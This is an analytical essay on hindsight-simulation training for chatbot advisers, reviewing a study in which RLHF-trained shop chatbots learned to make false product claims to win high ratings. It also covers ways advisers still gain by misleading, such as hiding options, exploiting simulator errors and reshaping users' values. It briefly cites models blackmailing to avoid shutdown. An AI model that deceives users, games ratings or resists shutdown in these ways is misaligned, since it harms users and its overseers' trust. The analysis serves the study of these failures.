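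The raters were also models. To check whether they judged as people would, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios from the training set. The model's preferred store matched the majority's choice in all ten, and its purchase decisions matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but ten scenarios are very few. If the true rate of agreement were only 75%, all ten would still match about 6% of the time. Comparing the model with the majority also leaves out the people who distrusted the chatbot. In a separate study, described later, people used the trained chatbots themselves, and the results also favour the view that immediate ratings mislead.

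Lying earns an unusually high reward in this task because the customer, unlike many real shoppers, can't look up the specifications, and bad reviews or returned televisions never lower the chatbot's reward. The experiment is closer to advice about investments, careers or medical treatment, which people often can't check when they rate it.

The share of unsupported answers also depends on the mix of cases. In two-thirds of the controlled scenarios, the honest answer about the cheapest option was disappointing or uncertain. If the cheapest option instead had the feature 80% of the time, with the rest split evenly between absent and unlisted, the rates in the table imply that about one "yes" in 22 would lack support before training and about one in six afterwards. A chatbot trained on that mix might give fewer unsupported answers than this, since its training would include fewer cases in which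 a false claim earned a higher rating than the truth.

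## How hindsight simulation works

Hindsight simulation leaves most of RLHF unchanged. It adds a simulated outcome, which the rater sees before choosing between two conversations.

### The loop

As in the experiments with immediate feedback, a model plays the user and decides what to buy. This model is the stand-in user. The new role is the world model, which simulates what follows from the decision. In the television shop, the stages are as follows:

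| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser answers | Product table, user's messages | A conversation |
| The stand-in user decides | The conversation, the user's requirement | A purchase, or none |
| The world model simulates | Facts about the products, the purchase | An outcome, such as "this set has only 4K" |
| The rater chooses | Two conversations with their outcomes | The preferred store |
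| Training | Many such choices | An updated adviser |

The stand-in user reasoned in writing before answering a multiple-choice question, and Liang and colleagues took the answer it gave the highest probability. They used a similar method for the rater's choice between stores. In the main experiments, they used Llama-3.1-70B as the stand-in user, world model and rater. They also tried the small adviser's own model as the world model, which simulated outcomes less accurately but still helped.

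Outcomes in the shop are easy for a world model to simulate, because a television's resolution is already fixed when the customer buys it. In the first version of the paper, Liang and colleagues describe the outcome as ground-truth information that the system provides. A world model for career advice would have to predict events that have not happened yet.

The last stage is ordinary PPO or DPO. Hindsight affects it only by changing which conversation wins each comparison. In the training formulas, the reward model scores a prompt and an answer without the outcome. So when PPO generates new answers, the reward model has to estimate how a rater with hindsight would have judged them. It can learn to penalise false claims about resolution if the prompt includes the product table, but otherwise it could learn only that certain kinds of answer tend to lead to bad outcomes.

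### Why simulate the consequences?

Simulation avoids the delay and harm of learning from real consequences. Liang and colleagues took more than two days to generate a full set of comparisons, whereas real results can take years to appear.

Simulation also allows a more controlled comparison between stores, because the same simulated customer can visit both with the same needs and the same products on offer. A real customer who buys a television from one store can't find out what would have happened at the other.

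Raters may also need less expertise. Liang and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for code to fit a curve to some data. One of two programs fits the data perfectly but does badly on new data, a problem called overfitting. A rater who doesn't know about overfitting would probably prefer that program. If the system first runs both programs on new data and reports the results, the rater can choose correctly without understanding the cause. Here, running the code provides the outcome, so no language model has to imagine it.

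### Partial and oracle hindsight

Liang and colleagues test two amounts of hindsight. With partial hindsight, the rater learns only what the customer would learn, such as whether the television they bought has 8K resolution. With oracle hindsight, the rater gets all the outcome information, including facts about the products the customer didn't buy. Partial hindsight is closer to real life, where customers rarely investigate the products they turned down.

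One of their dialogues shows what partial hindsight can miss. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks but couldn't see the prices. Two models had adjustable racks, one for $950 and one for $770. An adviser trained with partial hindsight said the $950 model was the only one that met the requirement, and the stand-in user chose it. The racks did adjust, so a buyer who saw only this outcome would have no reason to complain. But true utility was 770/950 (about 0.81) instead of 1. Oracle hindsight would have shown the buyer the cheaper dishwasher.

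Partial hindsight is even less informative when the customer buys nothing. In the study with human participants, buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, but non-buyers received no new information, so they based their second rating on the same evidence as their first.

### The hindsight value

For a single course of events, the hindsight value is simply the discounted sum U, added up after the events have happened. To compare it with the foresight value, we need its average over the outcomes that the world model considers possible. The two values are then

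Foresight: V(z) = Σₛ b(s | z) · EU(s, z)

Hindsight: H(z) = Σₛ w(s) · EU(s, z)

As before, s is the state of the world, z is the user's internal state after the conversation, and EU is the expected utility that follows from them. The formulas differ only in the probabilities. The foresight value uses b(s | z), the user's beliefs, which the adviser has influenced. The hindsight value uses w(s), the world model's probabilities for the possible states. Each simulated outcome is one sample from w, and training on many of them pushes the adviser towards a higher H.

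Liang and colleagues argue that developers can keep w independent of what the adviser says. If the world model is a language model, developers can leave the conversation out of its prompt, so the model receives the purchase but not the sales talk that led to it.

In the earlier example, no television has 8K resolution, but the shopper believes the chatbot's false "yes" with probability 0.9, so the foresight value of buying is 0.8. If the world model gives a probability of 0.05 that the set has 8K, the hindsight value is −0.9. An honest "no" leads to no purchase and scores 0 in both foresight and hindsight. A more persuasive lie might raise the shopper's belief to 0.99 and the foresight value to 0.98, but the hindsight value would stay at −0.9.

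The same holds if the world model is wrong. If it had given a probability of 0.3, buying would have scored −0.4, and the chatbot couldn't have improved that score by describing the television more attractively. The paper's central claim is that the adviser has no incentive to distort the simulated facts, even though they may be inaccurate, because its words don't affect them.

However, the adviser can still exploit errors already in the world model. If the world model gave the television a 0.7 chance of having 8K, a purchase would score 0.4, and training would favour a false "yes" over an honest "no". *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models as world models, warns that reinforcement learning will optimise against any simulator mistakes that an agent can exploit. If the adviser used the same model and information as the simulator, it would probably share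 the mistaken belief, and its "yes" would be an honest mistake.

Developers could also easily break this separation by accident. The prompt asks the stand-in user to explain its choice of television, and in the published dialogues the stand-in user repeats the adviser's false claim that the set has 8K. If developers passed this explanation to the world model along with the choice, they would pass on the false claim too. The argument also assumes that the adviser only talks. An adviser that could edit product listings or place orders could change the facts directly.

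### Two ways the adviser's words still matter

EU(s, z) still depends on the user's internal state z, since advice is meant to change decisions. But the formula rewards a better purchase whether the adviser's statements that led to it were true or false.

This path also includes the stand-in user, whose errors, unlike the world model's, can depend on what the adviser says. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones in 2,790 sales conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service. At several points in each conversation, a language model wrote the customer's next message, and another model classified this message and the real one. The simulated messages closely matched those of eventual buyers but made eventual non-buyers seem too interested. Real non-buyers showed resistance in 25.1% of their messages, compared with 13.5% for simulated non-buyers.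 Telling the simulator that it could lose interest did little to reduce this difference in accuracy between buyers and non-buyers.

Chen found almost no invented purchases, so the error may matter less in a shop where the stand-in user makes one decision and then leaves. It would matter more if an adviser learned from long conversations that pressure works. The earlier check can't rule this out. The stand-in user's decisions matched people's 95% of the time, but those people were judging scenarios with a requirement already set, whereas Chen's customers were deciding whether they wanted the service at all.

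The conversation can also affect the rating directly, because the rater still reads it. The hindsight value describes a rater who scores only the outcome, but the actual rater sees both the conversation and the outcome, and chooses the store whose service was more satisfactory. This lets the rater notice that the chatbot promised 8K when the television has 4K, and give credit for a clear explanation. But any claim that the outcome doesn't test can still impress the rater, just as it would without hindsight.

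### How far ahead must the simulation look?

A simulation has to stop somewhere, and the rater doesn't see what happens afterwards. Liang and colleagues limit the resulting error in Lemma 1. Take two advisers, and let D be the true difference between the utilities that their users get. Let D_N be the same difference when the count stops N steps into the future. Then

|D_N − D| ≤ γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

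where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards possible in one step.

The proof sums the discounted reward differences over the steps that the simulation leaves out. At any such step t, the two users' rewards differ by at most r_max − r_min, and discounting multiplies this by γᵗ. The first missing step is N + 1, so the discount factors add up to γ^(N+1) + γ^(N+2) + … = γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ).

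Theorem 1 applies this to a rater who follows the Bradley–Terry formula. If Δ is the true difference in return between two courses of events and ε is the error term from Lemma 1, the probability that the rater prefers the first lies between

σ(β(Δ − ε)) and σ(β(Δ + ε))

Suppose that γ is 0.9, rewards run from −1 to 1, β is 1, and the first course of events is truly better by one point. A rater who saw the whole future would pick it 73% of the time. With a limited view, the theorem gives these ranges:

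| Steps simulated (N) | Error term | Probability of picking the better one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | almost 0% to almost 100% |
| 20 | about 2.2 | 23% to 96% |
| 50 | about 0.09 | 71% to 75% |

With these settings, no two advisers can differ by more than 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so an error term of 18 rules out almost nothing. At 50 steps, the rater's choices are close to ideal. The number of steps needed depends heavily on γ. With γ at 0.99, which gives later results more weight, it takes more than 750 steps to bring the error term down to 0.09.

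These are worst cases, and the shop example is far from them. Its true utility depends on a single purchase, so the sum is complete once the customer has the television and knows what it can do. The theorem matters more for advice whose effects build up slowly, such as how to save for retirement.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem shows that seeing real outcomes over a longer period brings the rater's choices closer to ideal feedback. It doesn't directly address overpromising. Liang and colleagues treat ordinary RLHF as the case N = 0, but the lemma drops the steps the rater can't see. A real rater would guess what happens in those steps, and the adviser could influence the guess.

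The result can be extended to a rater who guesses about the future beyond the simulation. If the guesses stay within the possible range of rewards, the error in the difference is at most twice the original bound, or about 0.19 at 50 steps in the example. False promises about that unseen future can therefore sway the rater less as the simulation gets longer.

The theorem also assumes that raters correctly value the steps they see, as Liang and colleagues state in the first version of the paper. The dishwasher buyer did not meet this assumption, because the buyer saw the outcome but did not know about the $770 model and so could not tell that the purchase could have been better.

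A larger omission is the simulator's own errors. The lemma compares a shortened view of the future with the full one and assumes the shortened view is accurate. If each simulated reward could be wrong by 0.1 and γ is 0.9, the errors in one simulated future could add up to almost 1 over 50 steps, and the comparison between two futures could be wrong by almost 2. That is about twenty times the error from stopping at step 50, and simulating more steps would not reduce the simulator's error.

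Current simulators make many errors on hard tasks. Saban and colleagues asked 20 models to predict how an environment would respond to a new action, given the environment's history. The 1,632 tasks covered code, business software, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49.57% right. The average across models was 43% when the action changed nothing and 5% when it had unstated side effects. The scoring is strict, since one wrong value fails the whole answer, whereas a rater in the television shop needs only one fact. But advice about careers or money often has unstated side effects too, and the models did worst on tasks that involved them.

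Longer simulations can also drift from reality. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) tested two kinds of language model as simulators. Between the first five steps and the steps after the 25th, the pass rate on checks of the simulated state fell from 96.8% to 91.7% for one kind and from 96.1% to 89.4% for the other. Extending a simulation therefore reduces the error that Lemma 1 measures, but it may increase the error from drift, which the lemma ignores.

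Real data can limit the drift. *From Word to World* (2025) checked whether sequences of actions that worked in a simulation also worked in the real environment. In three structured text environments, a fine-tuned model scored between 91% and 96% on this consistency check. In a more open-ended setting, consistency was 56%, but it rose to almost 100% when the simulation started from real search results. The shop's product table similarly gives the simulation correct facts to start from, but many kinds of advice have no such table.

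Liang and colleagues also explicitly assume in their theory that the user's values stay fixed. Suppose a shopper wants an 8K television, but a chatbot persuades them that resolution hardly matters, and they happily buy a 4K one. The purchase is bad by the shopper's original values but good by their new ones. A rater who adopts the new values will give the chatbot a high rating for changing what the shopper wanted.

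*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this situation with a reward function that can change, so the same event can have different values before and after the AI's influence. The paper compares eight ways of deciding which values count and finds that each either can fail to prevent undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious to be practical.

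## What hindsight training achieved in experiments

To test their remedy, Liang and colleagues trained new advisers on hindsight ratings in the same simulated shop. Customers of these advisers made much better purchases but gave the advisers lower ratings.

### Results in the simulated shop

For Llama-2-7B, the averages on the scale from −1 to 1 were as follows:

| Feedback used in training | PPO: rating | PPO: true utility | DPO: rating | DPO: true utility |
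|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Partial hindsight raised true utility by 0.89 with PPO and by 0.69 with DPO compared with immediate feedback, and from −0.49 to 0.16 with SimPO. The same large model supplied the ratings with and without hindsight, so the use of an AI rater can't explain the difference.

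Ratings under partial hindsight were about 3.8 and 3.7 out of five, down from almost 5 for the chatbot that told customers what they hoped to hear. Some drop is unavoidable, because an honest chatbot has to disappoint customers when no television meets their needs. During hindsight training, ratings and true utility rose together.

With partial hindsight, PPO also no longer did worse than DPO, as both reached 0.18. This fits the idea that online training optimizes more strongly for whatever the ratings reward, which hurts customers only if the ratings reward false claims.

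A true utility of 0.18 is still modest. If each option has the required feature a third of the time, as assumed earlier, at least one of the three options has it 1 − (2/3)³ of the time, or about 70%. A perfect adviser would then score about 0.70, and one that talked every customer out of buying would score 0. On this assumption, hindsight training achieved about a quarter of the best possible score.

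In one published dialogue, a customer wanted to play 3D films. The hindsight-trained chatbot said that the listing for the $953 television didn't specify 3D support, and it recommended a $1,475 set, the cheaper of the two that did list the feature. Liang and colleagues chose the published dialogues as illustrations, and they also included a failure, in which the dishwasher adviser left out the cheaper suitable model.

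### Restaurants and courses

Hindsight also substantially raised true utility when Liang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to recommend restaurants and online courses.

The restaurant and course tasks are structured much like the shop task but use different features, such as the freshness of the pasta and the choice of vegan dishes for restaurants, or certification and career support for courses. The scoring rule is the same as for televisions. A student who insists on career support counts as well served if they pick the cheapest course that lists it, whether or not the support helps them find a job. The results therefore show that the method works with different products, but they don't show whether it works for advice whose consequences are harder to predict.

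### Changing the simulator

Average true utility was 0.06 higher with oracle hindsight than with partial hindsight under PPO, and 0.05 higher under DPO. Liang and colleagues report margins of about 0.03 for these averages. They label the margins standard deviations, but scores of −1, 0 and 1 vary far more than that between customers, so the margins are probably standard errors. If so, each gain is only about one and a half standard errors and could be due to chance, although both favor oracle hindsight.

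In the first version of their paper, Liang and colleagues argue from this small difference that the main problem must be misprediction and not limited observation. Their reason is that raters with partial hindsight still see only some of the facts, yet do almost as well as raters with oracle hindsight. But partial hindsight already reveals the most important fact, whether the purchased product has the required feature. Because both kinds of hindsight include this fact, the small difference can't show how much it contributed, only that the extra facts in oracle hindsight added little.

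Liang and colleagues also replaced the large world model with the adviser's own small model. PPO still reached a true utility of 0.12, which is 93% of the improvement that the large simulator achieved over immediate feedback. This is encouraging for developers, who may not have a stronger model to simulate outcomes for their best adviser. It also fits the theoretical claim that a simulator's mistakes do limited damage if the adviser can't influence them. However, outcomes in the shop are easy to simulate, so the test is weak evidence of how well a small model would simulate outcomes that nobody has recorded.

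### The study with people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They drew ten shopping scenarios at random from the 1,200 test scenarios and assigned 20 people to each. For each scenario, they randomly chose ten people to use a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and the other ten used one trained with partial hindsight. Both chatbots were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO.

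Each participant saw a list of products and was told what to look for, such as a television with 8K resolution. They could ask the chatbot about the required feature, ask about the price, or decide straight away. The researchers had generated the chatbot's replies in advance. After choosing a product or deciding to buy nothing, participants rated the service from 1 to 5.

Only buyers then found out whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could keep the product or return it. Liang and colleagues use the returns to measure regret. Participants paid no money for the products, and the median participant finished in just under five minutes.

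| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots about equally before they knew the outcome. After they learned it, the first chatbot's average rating fell by more than a point, while the second's barely changed.

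The averages and their spread also allow a rough estimate of what people bought. Suppose that every suitable purchase scored 1. A buyer's squared score is then always 1 and a non-buyer's is 0, so the average squared score equals the share of people who bought something. That average is the standard deviation squared plus the mean squared:

Immediate feedback: 0.87² + 0.16² ≈ 0.78

Partial hindsight: 0.60² + 0.43² ≈ 0.54

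Together with the mean scores, these shares imply that about 47% of the people advised by the first chatbot bought an unsuitable product, compared with about 6% for the second. The share who bought a suitable product rose from about 31% to 49%. Most of the benefit therefore came from preventing bad purchases, but hindsight training also helped more people find the right product. The return rate for the second chatbot, 23%, is higher than these estimates suggest, so some buyers may have returned products that met the requirement.

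### How strong is the human evidence?

Liang and colleagues used t-tests, which compare the difference between two averages with the variation that chance alone would produce. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the true averages were equal. They counted a result as significant if the p-value was below 0.001.

The differences in true utility and in ratings after the outcome were significant (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸ for both), as was the difference in regret (p = 5 × 10⁻⁵). The first chatbot's ratings also fell significantly (p = 4 × 10⁻⁹), but the second chatbot's ratings did not change detectably (p = 0.90).

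These p-values make the evidence look broader than it is. For true utility, the averages differ by 0.59. With 100 independent people per group, the standard error of that difference is

√(0.87²/100 + 0.60²/100) ≈ 0.106

The difference is then about 5.6 standard errors, which gives the reported p-value. So the test treats the 200 people as independent evidence, even though they shared ten scenarios and the chatbots' replies were prepared in advance. The test leaves little doubt that the second chatbot served people better in these ten scenarios, but it overstates how certain we can be about other scenarios.

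Counting scenarios instead of people still favours hindsight. Liang and colleagues report that the first chatbot gave made-up information in eight of the ten scenarios and the second in none. If chance alone had distributed those eight cases among the 20 chatbot–scenario pairs, all eight would belong to the first chatbot only about once in 2,800 times. The second chatbot may still make things up, though, since a chatbot that did so in a quarter of all scenarios would have about a 6% chance of a clean record in ten.

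Liang and colleagues also tested whether people's first impressions matched the quality of the advice. Ratings given before the outcome correlated with true utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot (p = 5 × 10⁻⁴) but showed no significant correlation for the other chatbot (p = 0.47). Customers of the honest chatbot tended to be happier with it when their prospects were good, while the satisfaction of customers who were misled was a poor guide to what they were getting.

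On average, the human raters did not clearly reward the misleading chatbot, but they did not penalise it either. They gave the Llama-3 chatbot trained on immediate feedback only 3.74, whereas simulated customers gave the Llama-2 versions almost perfect scores. The Llama-3 chatbot's lead of 0.05 over its hindsight-trained counterpart is much smaller than the standard error of about 0.14. People could still have rewarded false claims in scenarios where the honest answer was disappointing, as the theory predicts, without the averages showing it.

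The study shows that people benefit from an adviser trained with model raters, but nobody trained an adviser on these people's ratings, which might have taught it something different. The earlier check, in which the model's choices closely matched people's, only partly addresses this. In the published example from that check, participants chose between two stores selling vacuum cleaners without first learning whether the one they had picked was cordless. If the other scenarios followed the same format, the check supports using the model in place of people for foresight ratings, but it doesn't show whether the model's ratings change after bad news as people's do.

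The study also had no group that used the untrained Llama-3-8B, so the 0.59 gap in true utility can't be separated into the harm from immediate feedback and any improvement from hindsight. A company deciding whether to train on ratings at all would want to know each separately.

### Transfer to other tests

The benefits of hindsight training also extended to tests unrelated to shopping. On TruthfulQA, the hindsight-trained models were more accurate than the untrained ones. On HaluEval and TrustLLM's tests of sycophancy and privacy protection, they did better than the models trained on immediate feedback.

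It's surprising that learning to describe televisions accurately would make a model better at protecting private information. The model may have become more honest and careful in general. It may also have learned a simpler habit, such as saying "no" or "not specified" more readily, which would help on many tests where the likely mistake is to agree.

Later work on larger models gives reason for caution. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional scenarios that offered an unethical way to reach a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like those in the test, in which the AI behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. Adding ethical reasoning to the example answers reduced it to about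 3%, but training on scenarios so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate, broader audits.

Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave careful advice, worked better. It matched the improvement on the original test with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on a broad audit. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that models often need to learn why an action is right, and that examples of the right action may not be enough.

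Hindsight training looks more like their first attempt, because it rewards good answers in one narrow kind of situation and doesn't explain what was wrong with the bad ones. The benchmark gains are evidence that some honesty carries over anyway, but multiple-choice questions are an easy test of this. A harder test would take the model trained as a shop adviser, have it do a new job where a lie would please the user, such as advising on investments, and count how often it misled people.

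The result might also depend on the model's earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different synthetic documents about how they should behave, then fine-tuned them identically, and found that the models could end up with different values. Similarly, one adviser could learn from hindsight ratings to tell the truth while another learned only to avoid claims that customers would later check, and both would do well in the shop.

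A model can also do well on tests even if training has changed it little. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an experiment that used synthetic documents to give a model a belief that should have stopped reward hacking (earning reward through behaviour the designer did not want) from making it misbehave more widely. Behavioural tests suggested that the model had adopted the belief, but misbehaviour still spread once training rewarded hacking. The experiment did not use hindsight training, but it is a reason not to treat benchmark scores as proof that honesty would survive later training with bad incentives.

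### Did the simulated future matter?

Hindsight gives the rater both a missing fact and a view of what followed from the advice. In the shop experiment, these are almost the same. Liang and colleagues call the state after a purchase "Product arrival" and what the customer then observes "Revealed product features". The product table already listed the television's resolution, so showing the rater that line could have exposed the chatbot's false claim without simulating a purchase.

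The improvement may therefore come mostly from better-informed raters rather than from simulating the future. Developers could test this by training a third adviser on foresight ratings from a rater who knows the relevant fact. This rater would read that the recommended television has only 4K resolution, then choose between the stores without seeing a purchase or an outcome. The hindsight rater would learn the same fact after the customer bought the television. If both advisers reached a true utility of about 0.18, knowing the fact would be enough to explain the improvement.

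This test is fair only if the raters in both conditions have the same information. A rater with the whole product table would know more than one with partial hindsight, but might also overlook the important line. If the hindsight adviser still did better with matched information, the likely reason would be that raters find a false claim harder to excuse when they see that it led to a bad purchase. That would be an advantage of showing outcomes, but it would not require a model that can predict them.

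To test the value of prediction, researchers need a task where the raters' information does not already include the outcome. For savings advice, for example, they could give two raters everything known on a past date and show only one of them a simulation of the following years. They could then train an adviser on each rater's ratings and score both advisers against what actually happened. If the adviser trained with simulations did better, the simulations would have added something beyond the known facts.

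Liang and colleagues describe a task of this kind as an illustration, not an experiment. A model writes a mathematical proof that works under the user's assumptions but fails more generally, and a busy rater doesn't notice the flaw. Hindsight simulation would try the proof on new cases, including extreme ones, and report the results. No product table contains these results, so the simulation would have to produce them.

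Other researchers have applied simulated consequences to harder cases, but the results are inconclusive. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) describes a system that simulates the long-term effects of a model's advice. In one case study, the researchers recreated the decision behind Volkswagen's emissions scandal, leaving out the year and the names. The model's first answer would have allowed the cheating. When given the simulated consequences, the model warned of legal and reputational damage. This is only one example, and the researchers knew the real outcome when they chose it. A model trained on text about the scandal might also recognise it without the names.

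*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a small recommendation model on rewards from a simulator of user behaviour. The researchers test the simulator on predicting star ratings and writing reviews, and the recommender on picking the item a user preferred. This work extends the use of simulated feedback, but the simulator predicts how users will respond, not whether a product meets a requirement that someone can check independently.

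Neither project repeats the shop experiment, and no other group appears to have published a replication or detailed critique of it by December 2026. The evidence that hindsight training itself works therefore comes from one team, which used small models and tasks whose outcomes were already listed in a table.

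## What an adviser can still gain by misleading

Hindsight training removed most of the false claims that customers would discover after buying a product. But an adviser can mislead in other ways, and some of them still raise its ratings even when the rater sees an outcome.

### Options the buyer never sees

Liang and colleagues present the dishwasher dialogue mentioned earlier as an example of a failure. The hindsight-trained chatbot recommended the $950 model and didn't mention the $770 one. The customer remarked that they had heard nothing about the other options, but chose the $950 model anyway. In the same scenario, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that a $584 model had adjustable racks, although its listing didn't specify this.

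Liang and colleagues describe the hindsight-trained chatbot's answer as withholding information, but its claim that only the $950 model qualified was also false. Customers who are wrongly told that a dishwasher qualifies find out on delivery, but nobody buys a dishwasher that was wrongly ruled out, so that error stays hidden. Wrongly ruling out a product usually loses the adviser a sale that would have earned a good rating, but here the chatbot lost little because the $950 model satisfied the customer.

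The comparison prompt also shows the rater a conversation with another store's chatbot about the same three options, so the rater can learn about the $770 machine if that chatbot mentions it, but not if both chatbots leave it out. The omission may have been a small language model's mistake, since nothing in the shop rewards selling the more expensive machine. But concealing options would be rewarded if hearing about more of them, each with its own drawbacks, made customers less satisfied.

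Oracle hindsight would expose the omission, but it raised true utility by only 0.05 or 0.06 over partial hindsight. This small gain doesn't show that concealment is harmless elsewhere, because concealment can do little harm in this shop. Televisions there cost roughly $1,000, $1,500 or $1,850. If each scenario has one television at each price, and each television has the required feature a third of the time, two or more qualify in only 26% of scenarios. An adviser that always steered customers to the most expensive one that qualified would lower average true utility by about 0.09, and a gain of 0.05 would be a large part of that.

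For advice that isn't about shopping, oracle hindsight needs more than a product table. If an adviser tells a student about one career and omits a better one, the simulator has to estimate how the better one would have gone. The best solution is to simulate the same user taking several alternatives and show the rater the most successful one. Someone other than the adviser should choose the alternatives, since the adviser could leave the good ones out again.

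### Advice that the simulator overrates

Developers can stop the adviser's words from changing the simulated facts, but training can still teach the adviser to exploit the simulator's mistakes. This is more likely when the adviser has more options to recommend.

Suppose a well-known course is worth 0.5 to a student, and the simulator scores it correctly. Five obscure courses are worth 0.2 each. The simulator's score for each obscure course is off by 0.4, and is equally likely to be too high or too low. These errors average zero, but an overrated obscure course scores 0.6 and ranks above the well-known one. With one obscure course, this happens half the time. With five, the chance that at least one is overrated is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%.

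The adviser may not share the simulator's mistake. It might have figures showing that few graduates of the obscure course find jobs. A student who saw those figures would choose the well-known course, which scores lower in the simulation, so the adviser scores higher by leaving the figures out.

Liang and colleagues' test with a weaker simulator hints at this effect. When the adviser's own small model simulated the outcomes during PPO training, the average rating was 0.49, compared with 0.41 for the large simulator, but true utility was 0.12 instead of 0.18. Favouring overrated advice would produce this pattern. However, both differences are small enough to be due to chance, and a weak simulator might also fail to expose some false claims.

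Liang and colleagues expect their method to improve as world models become more accurate. In the example, halving the simulator's error to 0.2 solves the problem, because an obscure course then scores at most 0.4. But a stronger adviser may also consider more options and find rarer errors. If the simulator overrated only one obscure course in 50 by 0.4, the chance that an adviser's options included an overrated course would rise from about 10% with five obscure courses to about 98% with 200.

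Developers can also compare simulated results with real ones, and these checks should concentrate on the advice that training has come to favour. In the original example, the average error across a random sample of obscure courses would be near zero, even though nearly all the courses that the adviser recommended would be overrated.

### Lucky outcomes

Even with a perfectly accurate simulator, ratings can reward the wrong advice if the rater sees only one outcome. Suppose an adviser can recommend a safe savings plan, worth 0.5 for certain, or a speculative one, worth 1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. These numbers already account for the user's dislike of risk. The speculative plan is worth 0.2 on average, so the safe plan is better.

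Now a rater compares one simulated outcome of each plan. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the speculative plan wins with probability

0.6 · σ(0.5β) + 0.4 · σ(−1.5β)

The first term covers the futures where the speculative plan succeeds and beats the safe plan by 0.5, and the second covers those where it fails and falls short by 1.5. With β at 10, the rater almost always picks the better outcome, so the speculative plan wins about 60% of comparisons, compared with about 45% when β is 1. A rater who judges outcomes more accurately therefore gives a worse training signal here, because the size of the loss hardly affects that rater's choice.

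The reward model has to give each plan a single score, because it sees the advice without the outcome. With β at 10, it matches the 60% win rate by putting the speculative plan ahead by

ln(0.596 / 0.404) / 10 ≈ 0.04

The correct difference is 0.30 in the safe plan's favour. With β at 1, the reward model ranks the plans correctly but shrinks the difference to about 0.22. The order reverses when β exceeds about 3.1.

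*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general result that explains this. It defines "hidden context" as anything that affects ratings but that the reward model does not receive. A simulated outcome fits this definition. With hidden context, standard training ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that raters prefer an option to the others. This ranking can differ from the ranking by expected utility.

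Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Training on users' preferences makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly but hurts a minority badly. The speculative plan wins in a similar way, because it does slightly better in most futures, even though it does much worse in the rest. An adviser trained on single outcomes would gain by recommending the plan, and by playing down its risk when users would otherwise refuse.

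Showing the rater an average of several simulated outcomes helps quickly. With β at 10, the results are as follows:

| Outcomes averaged for each plan | Speculative plan wins | Its fitted reward minus the safe plan's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | +0.04 |
| 2 | 36% | −0.06 |
| 3 | 28% | −0.09 |
| 10 | 20% | −0.14 |
| Unlimited | 5% | −0.30 |

Two outcomes are enough to rank the plans correctly, although even with ten, the reward model understates the difference between the plans. Developers could also have raters score each outcome separately and fit the reward model to the scores by least squares. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this recovers the expected utility, which here is 0.5 for the safe plan and 0.2 for the speculative one. This method works only if raters use the scale consistently, so that an outcome scored −1 is as bad as an outcome scored 1 is good.

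Human raters can also be biased by how a decision turned out. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which students evaluated medical decisions and monetary gambles after being told the outcomes. The students rated the thinking as better and the decision maker as more competent when the outcome was good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first study with 692 participants instead of 20 and again found that outcomes influenced the ratings. Giving a human rater the odds and a single outcome may therefore not be enough, which is another reason to show several outcomes.

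### Changing what the user wants

Following advice can change what a user wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Carroll, Foote and colleagues, gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Training for her future satisfaction teaches the assistant that soothing her worries works better than encouraging healthy habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied. A rater who had Alice's new values and saw this outcome in a simulation would rate the assistant highly, even knowing all the facts.

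Carroll and colleagues use the term "final reward" for scoring everything by the values a person ends up with. They warn that it gives an AI "carte blanche for influence incentives", because it ignores the person's earlier values. In another example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he does not want but would later approve of. If Bob judges each step by his values at the time, the first step scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so the total for converting him becomes positive at the third step. If the converted Bob judges every step in retrospect, the total is positive from the first step.

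Feedback from real users suggests that hindsight can fail in a similar way when their beliefs change. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, and separately more than 500,000 that users had rated. Users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs from the AI, but far fewer when they had acted on its words in ways that didn't reflect their own values, for example by sending a personal message it had written.

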